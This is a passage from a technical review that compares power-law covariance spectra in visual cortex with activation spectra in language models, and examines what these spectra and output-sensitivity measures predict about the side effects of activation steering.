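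In a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units, the penalty made the network much more robust, although its training included no adversarial images. The penalty also increased the number of dimensions the network used, which fits slightly poorly with the trade-off, in which robustness is supposed to come from using fewer dimensions. The experiment compared only the 1/n penalty with no penalty, so it couldn't show that an exponent of 1 was better than any other.

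Gerum, Pirlot and colleagues (2022), in *Different spectral representations in optimized artificial neural networks and brains*, tested a range of exponents in similar networks. Fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, were most robust with exponents of about 2 to 3. Results for convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, depended on the task. On photographs of objects, accuracy was highest with exponents below 1, while robustness peaked at around 3. On handwritten digits, the exponent made little difference to robustness.

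Gerum and colleagues therefore doubt that an exponent of 1 causes good performance. Networks that learn a task well may end up with an exponent near 1, but forcing a network's exponent toward 1 may not improve its performance. Gerum and colleagues suggest that the brain may need more dimensions than their networks did because it handles many tasks rather than one. Their networks were all small image classifiers, and they note that the best exponent for transformers might be entirely different.

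*Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (Lima, Beyeler and colleagues, 2026) compared eight kinds of network trained to predict the activity of neurons in mouse visual cortex. The more accurate networks tended to have flatter spectra, closer to those reported in the mouse. This is a correlation across eight designs, and it concerns resemblance to the brain, not robustness. Together, these experiments show that changing a network's spectrum can change its robustness, but they don't support 1/n as the best value in general.

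A second experiment by Nassar and colleagues is more relevant to steering because it looked inside the network. The theorem relates a network's input to the activity at one layer, regardless of how the layers in between produce that activity. In a fully connected network with three hidden layers, the team whitened the second, which forced its spectrum to be flat. The network became much more fragile, and imposing a 1/n spectrum on the last hidden layer did not repair the damage. A 1/n spectrum at one layer therefore did not guarantee that the network as a whole responded smoothly.

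### What the theorem covers

A population's activity is x = f(s), where s is the stimulus, and the resulting behaviour is y = g(x). The smoothness theorem constrains f. If the spectrum of x is too flat, small changes in s must sometimes cause large changes in x. Steering keeps s fixed and replaces x with x + c·v, so its effect depends on g, which the theorem doesn't constrain. The steered activity may also be a pattern that no stimulus would produce, in which case f is irrelevant to it.

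The theorem has limited use for the later part of a language model, where the activation would be treated as the stimulus and the activity of a later layer as the response. A flat spectrum in the later layer would show that some small pushes have large effects, but a steep spectrum would not rule out such effects, as the response with 1,000 cycles illustrates. The theorem also concerns the average over stimuli that actually occur, whereas a steering vector may point in a direction in which activations rarely vary.

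Two circuits can respond very differently to the same push even if measuring their covariance spectra can't tell them apart. For example, two hypothetical circuits could have the same activity, with variances of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on along 1,000 directions. The first circuit outputs the activity's component along direction 1. The second outputs the component along direction 1,000, multiplied by √1,000, or about 32, so that both outputs normally vary by the same amount. Pushing the activity by one unit along direction 1,000 doesn't change the first circuit's output, but it moves the second's by about 32 standard deviations.

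## Spectral decay in language models

The activations of a language model also have a spectrum that falls roughly as a power law, and its slope changes as the model trains. Li and colleagues published the most detailed study of this in September 2025. They used models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters from two open families, OLMo-2 and Pythia, whose developers release checkpoints (copies saved at intervals during training).

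At each checkpoint, they ran the model on 15,000 passages of web text, each up to 512 tokens long, and recorded the final layer's activation at the last token. A token's activation depends only on the text up to that point, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole passage. They then calculated the effective rank and the spectral exponent α of the 15,000 activations.

### Three phases of pretraining

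Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token. The model's prediction error falls almost steadily, but effective rank falls, rises and then falls again. Li and colleagues call these three phases warmup, entropy-seeking and compression-seeking.

In the warmup phase, the activations collapse onto a few directions and the model's output is repetitive. In the entropy-seeking phase, effective rank grows two- to threefold, α falls, and the model's predictions come to match the statistics of short phrases in its training data. In the compression-seeking phase, variance concentrates along the dominant directions again, so α rises. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, happens in this phase. The same sequence appeared in intermediate layers. Li and colleagues plot α without tabulating its values, so their results are better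 evidence of how α changes than of its exact size.

The same three phases appeared in a toy model that turns its input into a few features and uses those to choose among classes. The final compression happened only when some classes were more common than others and there were fewer features than classes. Language models meet both conditions, because some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than d. The toy model learned to separate the common classes first. By the time it learned the rare classes, it had no spare directions, so it reused the dominant directions, which grew fastest.

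Across checkpoints, α correlated positively with accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, at 0.54 to 0.84 depending on the model. Both quantities change during training, so this is weak evidence that one causes the other. For *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 models with 4 to 75 million parameters under varied conditions. They focused on the matrix that converts the last activation into a score for each token. Processing more examples per update raised this matrix's effective rank but didn't reliably improve performance. The effective rank of the final-layer activations varied little and didn't explain the differences in performance either. These models are tiny, but the results suggest that a spectrum partly reflects how developers trained a model, not only what the model can do.

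### What chat training changes

Many steering experiments use chat models, which go through more training after pretraining. Li and colleagues measured effective rank in one such model, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3.1, through three stages of this training. Effective rank rose throughout supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and preference tuning, in which it learns to favour the better of two answers. It fell during the last stage, reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

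Reinforcement learning also seemed to narrow what the model tried. After this stage, it solved more maths competition problems than before when given 16 attempts at each, but fewer when given 256. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of a smaller OLMo-2 model. Later checkpoints fitted the fine-tuning conversations better, but their error on a different set of conversations stopped falling or rose slightly.

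If the simple overlap argument is right, supervised and preference tuning should reduce the side effects of steering by spreading activity over more directions, and reinforcement learning should increase those side effects. Nobody seems to have tested this. The argument also depends on the participation ratio, which does not necessarily rise when effective rank does.

Studies also differ on how fine-tuning affects the exponent α. Liu, Paquette and Sous report in *Evolution of the Spectral Dimension of Transformer Activations* that α rises with fine-tuning, whereas Li and colleagues saw it fall during preference tuning. The results may differ because the two teams studied different kinds of fine-tuning or fitted different parts of the spectrum.

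### The removal test

Li and colleagues also tested whether a model needs the directions with the most variance. They measured accuracy on SciQ after removing the top ten directions from the activations, and again after keeping only those ten. They repeated both tests with the top 50.

| Model | All directions | Without top 10 | Without top 50 | Only top 10 | Only top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
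| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.835 | 0.225 | 0.318 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.906 | 0.202 | 0.327 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.970 | 0.155 | 0.308 |

Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. OLMo-2-7B scored below that when only its top ten directions were kept. Removing those ten directions instead lowered its accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, or four questions if the team used the standard 1,000-question test set.

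The scores without the top directions are more informative than the scores with only those directions. Keeping ten directions of OLMo-2-7B's activations discards more than 4,000 others, and almost any ten would probably fail. Removing the top 50 could easily have hurt performance, but it made almost no difference. Li and colleagues don't report how much variance those 50 held. If the variances fell as 1/n, they held about half, which would mean the model can lose about half the variance in its activations and still do this task almost as well.

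The SciQ task is narrow because the model only has to rank four answers. Removing a direction that raises all four scores equally would leave accuracy unchanged, even though that direction could matter a great deal when the model writes freely. Testing fluency after the same removals would help detect such directions.

Accuracy on SciQ rises during the phase when variance concentrates in the dominant directions, but in the removal test the trained models answer just as well without those directions. The concentration may therefore be a by-product of whatever improves the answers.

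### From layer to layer

Li and colleagues worked mainly with the final layer, but operators usually steer in the middle layers, where the geometry can differ. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) estimated intrinsic dimension at every layer of five models, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Each model had 32 layers and activations with 4,096 coordinates. The team used the last token of 20-token passages, in batches of 10,000, and an estimator that extends Two-NN to more distant neighbours.

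Intrinsic dimension was on the order of ten, far below the 4,096 dimensions of the activation space. In four of the models, it began to climb at about layer 6 or 7, peaked, and had mostly fallen by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT-6.7B, the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five had another, usually smaller, peak near the last layer.

The main peak seems to reflect language processing. It was absent in untrained models, and shuffling the words of the text made it much lower. Around the peak, passages that had been close together at the input no longer were. These layers were also the first from which a simple classifier could extract grammar and meaning reasonably well. Models whose peak came earlier were better at predicting text.

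Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023) studied anisotropy, a linear measure that is high when activations vary mostly along a few directions. In models that generate text, they found that it was highest in the middle layers. These layers therefore look low-dimensional by anisotropy but high-dimensional by intrinsic dimension. Both can be true, because intrinsic dimension depends on the distances between close neighbours, while a few directions with very large variance can determine anisotropy. An operator deciding where to steer could therefore reach opposite conclusions from Two-NN and the participation ratio.

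There is less evidence about how the exponent changes with depth. *Evolution of the Spectral Dimension of Transformer Activations* reports exponents below 1 that rise gradually across layers. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) also reports power laws in activation spectra, but it is about training models faster.

In *Spectral Lens*, Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) trained models with 12, 36 and 48 layers using different batch sizes (the number of examples per update). Models with the same prediction error could still have clearly different spectra. A flatter spectrum early in training predicted that a model would need less text to reach a target error. In the 12-layer models, the average rank correlation within each design was 0.97. This result held for the deepest layer they recorded, but in the early and middle layers of the 36-layer models, the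 relation was weak or changed sign.

A brief search found no fitted exponent for the middle layers of a large chat model. This matters because the participation ratio is very sensitive to the exponent. If a single power law held across all 4,096 directions, the ratio would be about 210 for an exponent of 0.8, 48 for 1.0 and 16 for 1.2.

### A few coordinates can dominate

Real spectra can also depart from a power law at the top. Kulkarni and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a few "rogue dimensions", coordinates of the activation with unusually large values, dominate calculations of anisotropy. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) tracks extreme values of this kind, known as massive activations, through the training of the Pythia models and reports that they emerge in a regular pattern that a five-parameter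 formula can describe.

If we add one direction with 100 times the largest variance to the cloud whose variances fall as 1/n, the participation ratio falls from 48 to 1.2 and the effective rank from about 430 to 2.2. But an exponent fitted over ranks 100 to 200 barely changes, from 1.00 to 1.01. A single coordinate can therefore make activations look almost one-dimensional without changing the other 4,096 directions.

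Centring removes an outlier coordinate that has the same large value on every token, but it leaves most of the variance of one that is large on only a few tokens. The choice of tokens also affects which outliers are measured. Li and colleagues recorded only the last token of each passage, so they would miss any outlier that appears only near the start, which a study that uses every token would include.

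Outliers can also make a steering push much stronger than its nominal size suggests. Wu, Zhao and Chen set the length of the push as a share of the activation's typical length. Suppose one coordinate has a value of 300 and the other 4,095 each have a typical size of 1. The activation's length is then about 307, so a push of one tenth has a length of about 31, nearly half the other coordinates' combined length of 64.

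### Why text can produce a power law

Word frequencies in a language follow a power law known as Zipf's law. The most common word is roughly twice as common as the second, three times as common as the third, and so on. Huang, Fang and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* how these frequencies can determine the spectrum of a model's token embeddings, the vectors it looks up before the first layer.

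1. Suppose the k-th most common token makes up a share pₖ of the text, with pₖ proportional to k^−a.
2. Give each token a vector of length one, and suppose these vectors are all perpendicular.
3. Only the k-th token has any component along its own vector, so the mean squared component in that direction is pₖ.
4. Sorted by size, these values fall as k^−a, so the spectrum has the same exponent as the word frequencies.

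The tokens' meanings play no part in this. The same spectrum would appear if the model had assigned the vectors at random.

The token vectors can't all be perpendicular, because the vocabulary is larger than the number of dimensions, d. Huang and colleagues assume only that they are nearly perpendicular. That should be enough for the common tokens, but the rare ones have to share directions. For 50,000 tokens placed at random in 4,096 dimensions, with frequencies proportional to 1/k, a rough calculation suggests that the overlapping contributions of rare tokens would flatten the spectrum from about rank 1,000 onward.

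The proof covers only embeddings, while operators steer at deeper layers. But an exponent can persist through further processing. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) finds that when data with a power-law spectrum passes through random weights and then a nonlinear function, the output has exactly the same exponent. A trained transformer isn't a random layer, but this result shows that a power law deep in a network could come from the input rather than from anything the network has learned.

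In visual cortex, the smoothness theorem offers a different explanation for spectral decay, which is that responses can change gradually with the image only if the spectrum is steep enough. This explanation is hard to apply to text, which changes by whole tokens and not by arbitrarily small amounts as an image can. Adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Several exponents measured in language models also fall below the theorem's bound, which is possible in a finite layer but suggests that smoothness doesn't set the slope.

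The evidence also differs on whether the spectrum is inherited from the input. The mouse's spectrum kept its slope when Stringer and colleagues whitened their photographs. The equivalent test for a language model would use text in which every token is equally common. Shuffled text would also help, because it keeps the word frequencies but destroys the word order. If the exponent stayed the same on shuffled text, word frequencies alone would probably explain it. Cheng and colleagues ran models on shuffled text but measured intrinsic dimension, which fell in the middle layers. Word frequencies alone therefore can't account for intrinsic dimension, but they could still account for the exponent.

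### Comparing the measurements

The table sets the main measurements from brains beside the two language-model studies that describe their methods most fully.

| | Mouse visual cortex | Human visual cortex | OLMo-2 and Pythia | 12- to 48-layer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Stringer and colleagues; Pospisil and Pillow | Gauthaman and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
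| Recorded | About 10,000 neurons | Blood oxygen in voxels | Final layer, last token | Final layer, every token |
| Inputs | Photographs | Photographs | Web text | Web text |
| Noise removal | Two showings of each photograph | Repeated showings and held-out photographs | None | None |
| Centring | Yes | Yes | Assumed | Yes |
| Sample size | 2,800 photographs | About 10,000 photographs per person | 15,000 activations | 33.6 million activations (12-layer models) |
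| Ranks fitted | Above 10 | Almost four orders of magnitude | Not stated | 100–200, 200–400 or 400–800, depending on model size |
| Exponent | 1.01, or 1.20 in the reanalysis | 1.6 | Plotted, not tabulated | Roughly 0.6 to 1.0, early in training |

Comparisons within one study are mostly fair. Li and colleagues used the same method at every checkpoint, so the method is unlikely to have caused the rise and fall of α. The two mouse exponents are also comparable, because they come from the same recordings and differ only in the estimator.

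None of the comparisons between a brain and a model is fair. The highest exponents in *Spectral Lens* are close to the original figure of 1.01 for the mouse, but this is weak evidence of a common principle. cvPCA biased the mouse figure downwards, the two studies fitted their exponents over different ranks, and the mice looked at photographs while the models read text.

Language models have no trial noise to remove, but a limited sample still distorts their estimated spectra. Suppose activations with 4,096 coordinates had a variance of 1 in every direction. The spectrum estimated from 15,000 of them would still appear to decay, from about 2.3 to 0.23. *Spectral Lens* largely avoids this problem by using 33.6 million activations, but these come from only 512 long sequences, so differences between sequences, such as topic, are estimated from a much smaller sample.

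A fairer test would give people and models the same text, use the same number of samples for both, remove the noise from the brain data, and fit the exponents over the same ranks. Even if the exponents then agreed, they could have different causes.

### Does the exponent predict steering?

A brief search found no study that relates the spectral exponent of a model or layer to steering success or side effects. The closest work uses other properties of the activations. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested intrinsic dimension and the separation between classes, but not α. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that the density of a sparse autoencoder feature's neighbours predicts how steerable the feature is, although less well near the output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured how much steering changed a model's output on unrelated prompts. Across 27 concepts in Gemma-2-2B,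 this change had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the length of the steering vector.

α describes a whole layer, so it could help to choose between layers or models, but not between behaviours. Comparisons between layers can also be misleading. In the smaller model in *Look Before You Steer*, activations were about 2.5 times as long at layer 24 as at layer 22. The method scales its push by this length, so the same settings pushed about 2.5 times as hard at layer 24 and the text became incoherent. If α also rises with depth, it would seem to predict this failure even if the two were unrelated.

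The models from *Spectral Lens* would allow a cleaner experiment, because some have the same design and prediction error but different spectra. A researcher could build steering vectors for a simple property such as positive sentiment, apply them at the same relative length in each model, and compare the side effects. These models have had no chat training, so the results might not carry over to refusal or honesty. Batch size may also have affected properties other than the spectrum. But if side effects didn't vary with α even in these models, the exponent probably wouldn't help an operator choose where to steer.

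## Variance and influence: which directions the output depends on

A covariance spectrum doesn't show how strongly the output responds to each direction, as the two circuits with identical activity illustrated. Neuroscientists who study movement have long had to distinguish variance from influence, because the motor cortex is often active while the muscles are still.

### Activity that moves no muscles

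In *Cortical activity in the null space*, Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014) recorded from monkeys that saw a target, waited for a signal and then reached for the target along a straight or curved path. During the wait, neurons in the motor and premotor cortex already fire differently depending on the coming reach, although the arm stays still. Kaufman and colleagues proposed that the effects of this activity on the muscles cancel out. The standard explanation had been that the activity is a version of the movement command too weak to drive the muscles.

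Suppose two neurons excite a muscle equally, so that the muscle responds to the sum of their firing rates. If both speed up by five spikes per second, the muscle contracts harder. If one speeds up by five and the other slows down by five, the sum stays the same and the contraction doesn't change. The direction (1, 1) is therefore output-potent, and (1, −1) is output-null. Activity can vary widely along an output-null direction without causing movement.

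To test this, the team estimated how muscle activity depends on cortical activity during the reach, then applied the same relation to cortical activity during preparation. The changes during preparation largely cancelled out in their estimated effect on the muscles. Output-null activity also seemed to explain most of the drop in preparatory activity between the premotor cortex and the primary motor cortex, which suggests that one brain area can keep activity from reaching another in the same way.

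The output-null idea may not hold for every kind of movement. In a commentary on the paper, Lebedev (2017) called the model potentially paradigm-shifting but argued that it appears to contradict some earlier results. Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, studied the part of the monkey's frontal eye fields that helps the eyes follow a moving object. Preparatory firing there predicted the coming eye movement, which it shouldn't do if it were output-null. They propose that this area sets a gain, a number that multiplies the response to visual motion. While the monkey looks at something still, there is no motion to multiply, so the gain can rise without moving the eyes. On this account, whether a direction affects the output depends on the input at that moment.

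### The same split in a language model

Neuroscientists have to estimate the link between cortex and muscle from recordings. In a language model, researchers can calculate the effect of a small push δ exactly enough by differentiation:

1. The push changes the last layer's vector by about Jδ. The Jacobian J is the table of derivatives of the last layer's coordinates with respect to those of the steered layer.
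2. The model scores each token by taking the dot product of the last layer's vector with that token's output vector, w. The push therefore changes the token's score by w·Jδ.
3. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between the changes matter. For a small push, the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, is half the variance of these changes, with each token weighted by its current probability.

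In symbols,

KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ

where H is the covariance of the tokens' output vectors under the model's current prediction. For a push of length one, δᵀGδ is the output sensitivity in that direction. If it is zero, the direction is output-null, at least for small pushes.

For example, suppose a model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and a push raises the first token's score by 0.2. The variance of the change is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.01, so the divergence is about 0.005. If the model gave the first token a probability of 0.99, the same push would cause a divergence of only about 0.0002. G therefore changes from one prediction to the next, much as the effect of the gain signal depends on what the monkey sees. The covariance spectrum of a layer, by contrast, is a single average over a body of text.

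### High variance, little influence

Take a layer with two coordinates and suppose that G is the same for every prompt.

| | Direction 1 | Direction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the activations | 100 | 1 |
| Output sensitivity | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| Divergence from a push of length 1 | 0.00005 | 0.05 |
| Divergence from a push of one standard deviation | 0.005 | 0.05 |

Direction 1 holds 99% of the variance, and the activations have a participation ratio of 1.02, but the output depends more on direction 2. A push of a given length changes the output a thousand times as much along direction 2 as along direction 1. When the pushes are scaled to the natural variation along each direction, direction 2 still has ten times the effect. Anyone who looked only at the spectrum would call the layer one-dimensional and might ignore direction 2.

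The variances depend on the choice of coordinates. Suppose an engineer multiplies the second coordinate by ten at this layer and divides it by ten before the next layer uses it. The model's output stays the same for every prompt, but both variances are now 100, so the participation ratio has risen from 1.02 to 2. The sensitivity along direction 2 has fallen from 0.1 to 0.001, because a push must now be ten times as long to have the same effect. Two models can therefore produce identical outputs and have different covariance spectra.

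The covariance spectrum alone can't determine how far a push disturbs other behaviours, because the spectrum can change while the model's behaviour stays the same. This is a problem for premise 3 of the steering argument, which claims that dimensionality determines the size of the disturbance. But a real model's coordinates come from training and aren't arbitrary, and training could link variance to influence in a regular way. Experiments would have to test whether it does.

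### Measuring output sensitivity

Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compared the formula's predictions with the measured change in output for 99 combinations of model, depth and steering objective. The formula had no fitted parameters. The median ratio of measured to predicted divergence was 1.000, and the ratios ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. The 11 models had between 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters, fewer than the 7 or 8 billion in the models used in many steering experiments.

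The formula must hold for small enough pushes, because the divergence is zero without a push and any smooth function is roughly quadratic near its minimum. The test is useful because it shows that researchers can compute G accurately in advance and that the formula works for pushes large enough to measure.

Picozzi also measured the sensitivity spectrum at the last layer, where the output vectors act directly. The nth largest eigenvalue of H was roughly proportional to 1/n for n between 2 and 80, in models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. At a middle layer, G also includes the effect of all the layers between it and the output, and Picozzi found the sensitivities more uneven there.

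The slope at the last layer comes largely from the model's token probabilities. Picozzi multiplied each token's probability by the squared distance of its output vector from the average output vector, then sorted the results. The exponent of the sorted values typically differed from the measured exponent by only 0.04. Huang and colleagues explain the spectrum of token embeddings similarly, but they use the frequencies of tokens in a body of text instead of the probabilities in one prediction.

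Two spectra can have the same slope even if their directions are unrelated, so this 1/n may not be related to the 1/n in recordings of mouse visual cortex, or to the exponents near 1 in some language models' activations. Suppose a layer has 4,096 directions, and both its variances and its sensitivities fall exactly as 1/n. If the direction with the most variance is also the most sensitive, and so on down the list, the layer's natural variation changes the output about 380 times as much as it would if the order of the sensitivities were reversed, even though both spectra are the same in the two cases.

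### Steering with the output in mind

Once researchers know G, they can find the push that changes a target behaviour while changing the output as little as possible. If q is the gradient of the target's score, a small push δ raises the score by q·δ. The push that achieves a given increase with the smallest divergence is proportional to G⁻¹q. In practice, researchers add a small constant to G's diagonal, because some sensitivities are so close to zero that dividing by them would give enormous pushes.

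In the two-dimensional example, suppose the target score rises by one for every unit of movement in either direction, so q is (1, 1). The steepest route is to push equally in both directions, and the push (0.5, 0.5) raises the score by one with a divergence of about 0.0125. A push along G⁻¹q that raises the score by the same amount runs almost entirely along direction 1 and has a divergence of about 0.00005, which is 250 times smaller. The better push follows the high-variance direction here because that direction has little influence on everything else.

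In real models, the reduction in divergence is smaller but still large. Picozzi moved activations towards a target in many small steps and recalculated the direction at each one. Using G instead of following the gradient reduced the total divergence over the steps by a factor of about 11 to 127, depending on the model, the objective and the size of the change. As the change grew larger, the advantage fell further below the local prediction.

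These pushes were specific to each prompt, whereas a steering vector has to work on all of them. In a further test on four models with 410 million to 1.5 billion parameters, Picozzi built a single push from four prompts and applied it unchanged to eight others. The objectives were preferring true statements and avoiding sycophancy. In every setting, the push moved the new prompts in the right direction on average. To limit side effects, Picozzi averaged G over four reference prompts, and the output on their continuations changed about three to six times less than with the plain gradient. This test is closer to ordinary steering, but Picozzi measured side effects on the reference prompts the method was designed to protect, so the reduction could be smaller on other prompts.

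The plain gradient may also be a weaker baseline than the vectors people use in practice. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the same idea with several established methods, including difference in means, on models of up to 8 billion parameters. They adjusted each method to change the target by the same amount, then measured how much the probabilities of unrelated tokens changed. At early and middle layers, difference in means typically changed them 2.2 times as much as *FishBack* in Llama-3-8B and 1.8 times as much in Qwen3-8B. *FishBack* did better in about 70% of cases.

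Wang and colleagues' experiment targeted verb forms, such as changing "run" to "runs". It is easy to list the tokens that belong to such a target and treat all other changes as side effects, but no such list exists for honesty. Their proof that the smallest total change also has the smallest side effects assumes that the target separates cleanly from the rest of the prediction. The method also takes a lot of computation, with up to a few hundred partial runs of the 8-billion-parameter models for each case. Even so, both studies found that vectors with the same effect on a target can differ several-fold in their side effects, and that output sensitivity helps to find the better ones.

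### Vectors trained to reproduce reinforcement learning

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, give the most direct evidence on where effective steering vectors lie relative to the variance. They used reinforcement learning to train five models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following problems whose answers a program can check. They then froze each original model's weights and trained one vector for each of layers 5 to 20, so that adding these vectors would make the original model imitate the improved one.

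The vectors were the same for every prompt and token, yet they recovered over 85% of the improvement on most tasks. For Qwen3-4B, the vectors had 40,960 trained parameters in total, about a hundred-thousandth as many as the model has.

Cai and colleagues then found the principal directions of the original model's activations and calculated how much of each vector's squared length lay in the tenth of those directions with the most variance. A random vector would have 10% there. In tests on four scientific subjects, the trained vectors had only 1% to 2%, so they lay almost entirely outside the directions in which activations vary most. In a model with 2,560 coordinates, the top tenth is 256 directions, which would hold about 73% of the variance if the nth direction's variance were proportional to 1/n.

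In another test, they restricted the vectors to the top 30% of directions, and accuracy barely improved during training. Even then, only about 15% of the vectors' squared length lay in the top tenth of all directions, compared with the 33% expected by chance. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that models could still answer science questions after losing their 50 directions of largest variance.

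High-variance directions could still have a large effect on the output without helping to produce the particular improvement required of the vectors. Cai and colleagues' work on training stability suggests that these directions do matter. In reinforcement learning runs that later collapsed, the activations began to shift along the top tenth of directions before the scores fell. Removing the part of the gradient along those directions kept the runs stable, while removing other parts helped much less. These runs changed the model's weights, so the result may not apply to steering, but it gives some reason to expect that pushing activations along high-variance directions can do damage.

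The vectors also worked less well near the output. Varying their strength from token to token while keeping the direction fixed improved them there, so the constant strength was part of the problem. Cai and colleagues tested the method only on tasks with checkable answers, not on open-ended writing or traits such as honesty.

They also tested whether the first set of vectors was the only one that worked. They trained seven more sets, requiring each new vector to be perpendicular to all earlier ones at the same layer, and tested each set alone. On science questions with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the first set reached 67.5% accuracy and the eighth reached 62.0%. This 5.5-point drop is a larger share of the improvement from steering than of total accuracy, because the unsteered model already answers some questions correctly. The decline across sets was smaller in larger models, much as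 Wollschläger and colleagues found larger cones of refusal directions in larger models.

### Different vectors, same effect

Perpendicular vectors can have the same effect. In the muscle example, exciting the first neuron pushes neural activity along (1, 0), and exciting the second pushes it along (0, 1). These pushes are perpendicular, but both raise the muscle's activity by the same amount because their difference, (1, −1), is output-null.

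*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) generalizes this. If a direction v₀ has no effect on the token scores, then the steering vectors v and v + v₀ steer the model identically. The vector for honesty or politeness is then not identifiable in the statistical sense, because no test of the model's output can show which of the two is the "true" one.

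The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends on v₀ existing. The vocabulary has far more tokens than there are coordinates, so every direction could affect some token's score. The paper's stated assumptions require only that steering has some effect, which doesn't guarantee that some direction has none. The argument that such directions exist relies on the Jacobian having a low effective rank, but that shows only that some directions have weak effects, which can add up over a long push.

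The direction must also leave the output unchanged for every prompt. If the activation space has two dimensions, and the output depends only on the first coordinate for one prompt and only on the second for another, each prompt has an output-null direction but they share none. The proof treats the Jacobian's null directions as if they were the same for every prompt. It also covers only small pushes, as Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge.

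Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the number of output-null directions by counting directions in which activations hardly vary. At the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, only 59 of 4,096 directions had a variance above their threshold, and they describe the rest as inert. But 200 prompts with one activation each can show variance along at most 199 directions, so by this method, at least 95% of the space would count as inert in any model of this width. The method also assumes that low-variance directions have little influence on the output, an inference that fails in the two-dimensional example. The vectors trained by Cai and colleagues work even though they lie mostly in low-variance directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath note that they didn't check whether the directions they counted match the Jacobian's null directions.

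In their behavioural tests, they added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for five traits, including formality and truthfulness, and scored the resulting text with automatic classifiers. The differences in score were small, averaging 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-3B. But in a later comparison across different kinds of prompt, the differences reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness.

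However, adding the perpendicular vector at the same length as the steering vector changed the token scores 54% to 105% as much as the steering vector did. An output-null vector would not have changed them. Some of this change could be an equal shift in every token's score, which would not affect the probabilities, but nothing suggests that most of it was.

Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that adding the perpendicular vector changed the scores less than replacing the steering vector with a random one. We should expect this even if every direction is equally influential, because replacing a vector removes one effect and adds another. If the two effects are equally large and unrelated, the combined change is √2 times as large as the change from adding one vector, so adding should change the scores about 0.71 times as much as replacing. The measured ratios were 0.67 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.47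 to 0.68 for Llama. Llama's were lower mostly because its perpendicular vectors had less effect than its steering vectors.

The experiments therefore support a weaker claim, which doesn't depend on output-null directions existing. A politeness classifier reduces the output to one number. For small pushes, that number depends only on q·δ, so in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a vector can change in 4,095 independent directions without affecting the score. Most of these changes still affect other aspects of the output. This is consistent with Braun and colleagues' finding of nearly perpendicular vectors for the same behaviour.

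Different steering vectors can have the same effect on the target, which limits what we can learn from a successful vector about how a model represents a trait. It also lets an operator choose among those vectors to reduce side effects, as Picozzi and *FishBack* do. Testing the target alone can't guide that choice.

### What a covariance spectrum can say about control

The covariance of the activations is still useful for judging how large a push is relative to their normal variation. In the two-dimensional example, a push of length 5 is half a standard deviation along direction 1 but five standard deviations along direction 2, well outside the usual range. This comparison requires the variance along the steering vector, which can't be calculated from the spectrum alone.

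Activation strength also predicts influence fairly well in some settings. Picozzi switched off individual features of a sparse autoencoder 303 times in a model with 410 million parameters. A feature's activation strength had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the resulting change in output, compared with 0.997 for the formula with G. The high correlation for activation strength alone is unsurprising, because removing a strongly active feature makes a large change to the model's activations. It doesn't show that a push of fixed length changes the output more along high-variance directions.

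Combining the two measurements would avoid the coordinate problem. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the eigenvalues of GΣ measure how much the activations' natural variation changes the output. In the example, they are 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01 for direction 1 and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for direction 2. Direction 2 has 1% of the variance but accounts for 91% of the effect on the output. After the engineer stretches the second coordinate, direction 2 has half of the variance, but the eigenvalues do not change, so their participation ratio remains 1.2.

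A dimensionality of this kind would at least describe the model's behaviour rather than its coordinate system. But it would still be a single number for a whole layer, and would count every change in output equally, whether or not an operator wanted it. Predicting the side effects of a particular steering vector also requires knowing which behaviours the changed tokens belong to.

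## Side effects: how a push on one behaviour reaches others

The simplest way to predict side effects is to assign each behaviour a direction in activation space and measure how much the directions overlap. Two random directions in D dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√D, because the squares of a unit vector's D components add up to one.

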